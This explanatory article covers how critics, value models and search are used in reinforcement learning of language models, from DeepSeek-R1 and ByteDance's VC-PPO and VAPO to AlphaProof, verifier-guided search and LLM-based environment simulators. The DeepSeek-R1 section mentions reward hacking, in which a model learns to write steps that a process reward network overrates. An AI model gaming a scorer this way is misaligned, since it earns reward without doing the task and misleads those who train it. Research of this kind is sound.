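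This partly corrects itself over many attempts. If the substitution appears in 60% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, a group with two correct and six wrong attempts contains it, on average, 1.2 times among the correct attempts and 1.2 times among the wrong ones. Its total weight is then 1.2 × 1.73 − 1.2 × 0.58 = 1.38, so training still favours it, but the signal is noisier than it would be with accurate step values.

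### What failed in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO. It also records two early attempts to judge partial solutions, both of which DeepSeek abandoned.

One method DeepSeek tried was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping it. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The language model also learns to write steps that the network overrates, a form of reward hacking, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the network. For the same reason, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a companion version, with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

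DeepSeek's other attempt was a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's. A value network guided the search for answers to training questions. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value network on the results and repeated the cycle. Searching with a pretrained value network improved the answers, but repeating the cycle did not keep improving the language model, because it was hard to train a value network that could judge small steps. Text also branches far more than chess, with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step instead of a few dozen moves.

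This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it helped. The method passes the outcomes of attempts back through the tree and uses the resulting values to compute a separate advantage for each step.

### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) traces PPO's failure on long solutions to two errors in how developers usually train the critic.

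The first error comes from the critic's starting point, which is often a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. The reward model gives lower scores to unfinished text, so the critic's estimates rise along the answer even when the solution isn't improving, and PPO counts each rise as progress. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.001 with every token. PPO usually gives each later TD error λ = 0.95 times the weight of the one before, so the advantage of a token far from the end is inflated by 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. In the experiments, early tokens had the most inflated advantages. The answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

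To correct this, Yuan and colleagues first kept the language model fixed, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on the final results. They call this value pretraining.

The other error comes from the length of the text. With λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 in the critic's target, and a reward 1,000 tokens away has practically none. The target is then almost entirely the critic's own estimates, whose errors accumulate over long tasks. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* warns that making the critic as large as a language model does not remove the risk of instability. Yuan and colleagues set λ = 1 for the critic, so it learns from the final result without bootstrapping, but kept a lower λ for the policy.

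They tested the corrected method, VC-PPO, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% of the problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With twice that limit, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO and GRPO were almost equal on science questions and programming problems. Most of the training data was mathematical.

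The most informative test varied λ for the policy. When λ = 1, the policy's advantage is the final result minus the current estimate, so the critic's later estimates are not used. This version solved 29.4%, less than GRPO. With λ = 0.99, which uses the later estimates, it solved 41.9%. The critic's estimates within a solution were therefore accurate enough to help, at least when its own training did not depend on them.

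*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both corrections and makes λ for the policy depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l).

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. VAPO also makes four changes unrelated to the critic, such as extra imitation of correct answers. The table shows VAPO's AIME scores when ByteDance left out one change at a time. DAPO is an improved critic-free method.

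| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without one of the other four changes | 46–55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The corrections to the critic made the biggest difference, but they don't account for all of VAPO's lead. VAPO, like DAPO, includes a change that lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster, and without it VAPO scored 46, less than DAPO. The ten-point lead is also only three of the exam's 30 questions. Neither ByteDance paper tests whether the corrected critics can pick the best of several next steps, the task on which the critics in the VinePPO experiments did little better than chance.

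The comparison with DeepSeek is inexact because, as Yuan and colleagues note, DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. They also mention an internal ByteDance model that reached 74 on AIME with VC-PPO, but give no further details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use critics to train their strongest models, so the published experiments may not reflect what those companies do now.

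### AlphaProof: learned values with a proof checker

Some programs avoid the difficulties DeepSeek had with tree search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The state lists the known facts and the goals that remain. An action is a tactic, a short command that Lean either carries out or rejects. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed.

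Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so the best possible value obeys

V(s) = max over tactics of { −1 + min over the resulting goals of V(s′) }.

If a tactic produces two goals, one that needs three more tactics and one that needs five, the value is −1 − 5 = −6, whereas adding the branches would give −9. The equation has the same form as the one for chess, with the hardest goal in place of the opponent's best reply.

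AlphaProof's tree search uses a network with three billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate values. After learning from ordinary text and code, the network trained on 300,000 steps from human proofs, then on AlphaProof's own attempts at about 80 million formal problems. Another language model had produced the formal problems by translating about a million informal ones into Lean. Some translations were inaccurate, but even those are precise statements that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

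By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions could not match this even with far more simulations. Increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points, and further training on variants of the problem it was solving added another 15 points. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score, though this took days.

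A wrong value estimate can make AlphaProof waste time on a hopeless branch, but it can't make a false proof pass, because Lean checks the proof. Lean's checks also give the network reliable results to learn from, while DeepSeek's rules checked only the final answer, which can be correct even when the steps are faulty. The two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much of AlphaProof's success is due to the checker.

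### When search relies too much on a scorer

Without a checker for each step, the search depends on a learned scorer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied what happens as the search gets larger. Their program keeps b partial solutions. At each step, the language model proposes eight continuations of each, and the program keeps the b continuations that the scorer rates highest.

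They tested two scorers: a value model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a process reward model that scores the correctness of each step. For comparison, the language model also wrote b complete solutions independently, without a scorer. A method succeeded if at least one of its b solutions was correct. The table shows the search's success rate minus that of the independent attempts, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B.

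| Problems | Value model, b = 1 | Value model, b = 32 | Process reward model, b = 1 | Process reward model, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| MATH, level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| MATH, level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search did better than the independent attempts when it produced one solution and worse when it produced 32, although it generated about eight times as many steps. It fell furthest behind on hard or unfamiliar problems, where guidance would be most useful.

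Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the value model. In 77–89% of them, the program had generated steps that could still lead to the right answer but had discarded them all.

A search over partial solutions can fail by discarding all its good candidates. If the risk of this is 5% at each of ten steps, the search can succeed at most 60% of the time. Independent attempts don't have this weakness. If each has a 10% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 succeeds.

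Generating more candidates for the same number of places did not help and sometimes made the results worse. As in Q-learning, the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose the scorer's errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, and one good candidate has a true value 0.9ε higher than the bad ones. Suppose also that the scorer's error on the good candidate is near zero. Among eight bad candidates, the largest error is 0.78ε on average, so the good candidate usually ranks first. Among 64, the largest error is 0.97ε on average, so a bad candidate usually ranks first. Optimising an imperfect score harder therefore selects more strongly for its errors. Yu and colleagues found most failures at steps where few candidates were good.

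Relying less on the scorer helped. When the program chose candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, it kept a good one more often, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution instead of the partial one also helped.

Having one correct solution among 32 is useful only if a checker such as Lean or a set of software tests can identify it. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might postpone the point at which search falls behind.

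### Credit for turns and tokens

An agent that works on a computer alternates between writing a response, such as a command, and reading the result. Language-model agents already complete long tasks of this kind, so current research on critics focuses on training the agents more efficiently.

GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. A critic can estimate the value of each turn separately. Estimating once per turn instead of once per token also shortens the chain of estimates, much as longer targets do for robots. If an agent writes 100 tokens per turn, a reward 30 turns away is 30 estimates away instead of 3,000. But a single number per turn cannot identify which part of a command was wrong.

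Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, therefore trained one critic with two outputs, a value before each turn and a value before each token. The program calculates an advantage for the turn and one for each token, then combines them:

advantage of a token = turn advantage + α · (token advantage − average token advantage in that turn).

Suppose the turn advantage is 0.3, α = 1 and the turn has three tokens with advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the combined advantages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These still average 0.3, so the turn estimate sets the overall credit and the token estimates only divide it among the tokens.

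Using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, VETTA completed 95.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 76.0% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It did better than GRPO, PPO and a version of PPO with only turn values in all four of the paper's test environments. Like VC-PPO, VETTA trains its token values on the sum of later rewards, without bootstrapping.

The critic could also be much smaller than usual. In tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, a critic with only the first two of a language model's 28 layers produced better agents than one with all 28, and took about 90% less time to run and train. Chen and colleagues show that the extra layers were unnecessary in these tests, but don't explain why they made the agents worse. They calculated their error ranges by running each trained agent three times rather than by repeating the training, so some of the smaller differences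 could be due to chance.

### Language models as simulators

When a language model writes a proof, the next state is the text with one more token, but when it types a command, the next state depends on files, servers and web pages. Practice on real systems is slow to set up, and some actions can't be undone, so researchers have trained language models to predict what the computer would return.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two such models. They learned from more than ten million recorded interactions in seven settings, including command lines, web search and Android phones. Alibaba had GPT-5.2 score the accuracy of their predictions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the real results. The larger model averaged 58.7, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4. It scored highest on software engineering, at 68.5, and lowest on web search, at 37.8, because search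 results depend on facts that change constantly.

Alibaba then used the larger model to train other agents and tested them in real environments. In some runs, the simulator also received instructions. For tool use, these described the system's hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and added difficulties such as errors or incomplete results. The table shows a smaller Qwen agent's scores.

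| Test | Before | Trained in plain simulation | Trained in simulation with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (using software tools) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (using software tools) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

Plain simulation helped little or not at all. Alibaba says this is because the simulator needs a detailed description of the starting state and has to invent one if none is given. But the instructions also made the practice harder in useful ways, so the table doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

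For web search, Alibaba had the simulator invent fictional worlds. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it is less likely to mistake invented facts for real ones. After the same amount of training, agents that practised there scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for agents that practised with a real search engine. The simulated search results were designed to leave out details, so the agents learned to open more full pages than those that practised with the real search engine, whose summaries often contained enough information.

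Learning to predict results can also improve an agent directly. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen agent only to predict the next result, then gave it real tasks without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that a new delivery route would be enough, and it changed settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the address before any routes and reject it, so it added the address to the list of known recipients and solved the task. This is one-step lookahead in words, and it depends on a correct prediction. The agent's stated predictions were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after.

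A simulator that keeps its state only in the text of the conversation can contradict itself. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) instead stores the state as structured data, along with rules reconstructed from records of the real system. Before each reply, it reads the stored state, works out which entries the action changes, and checks what the agent has already seen. A file the agent created ten turns earlier should then still appear when the agent lists the folder.
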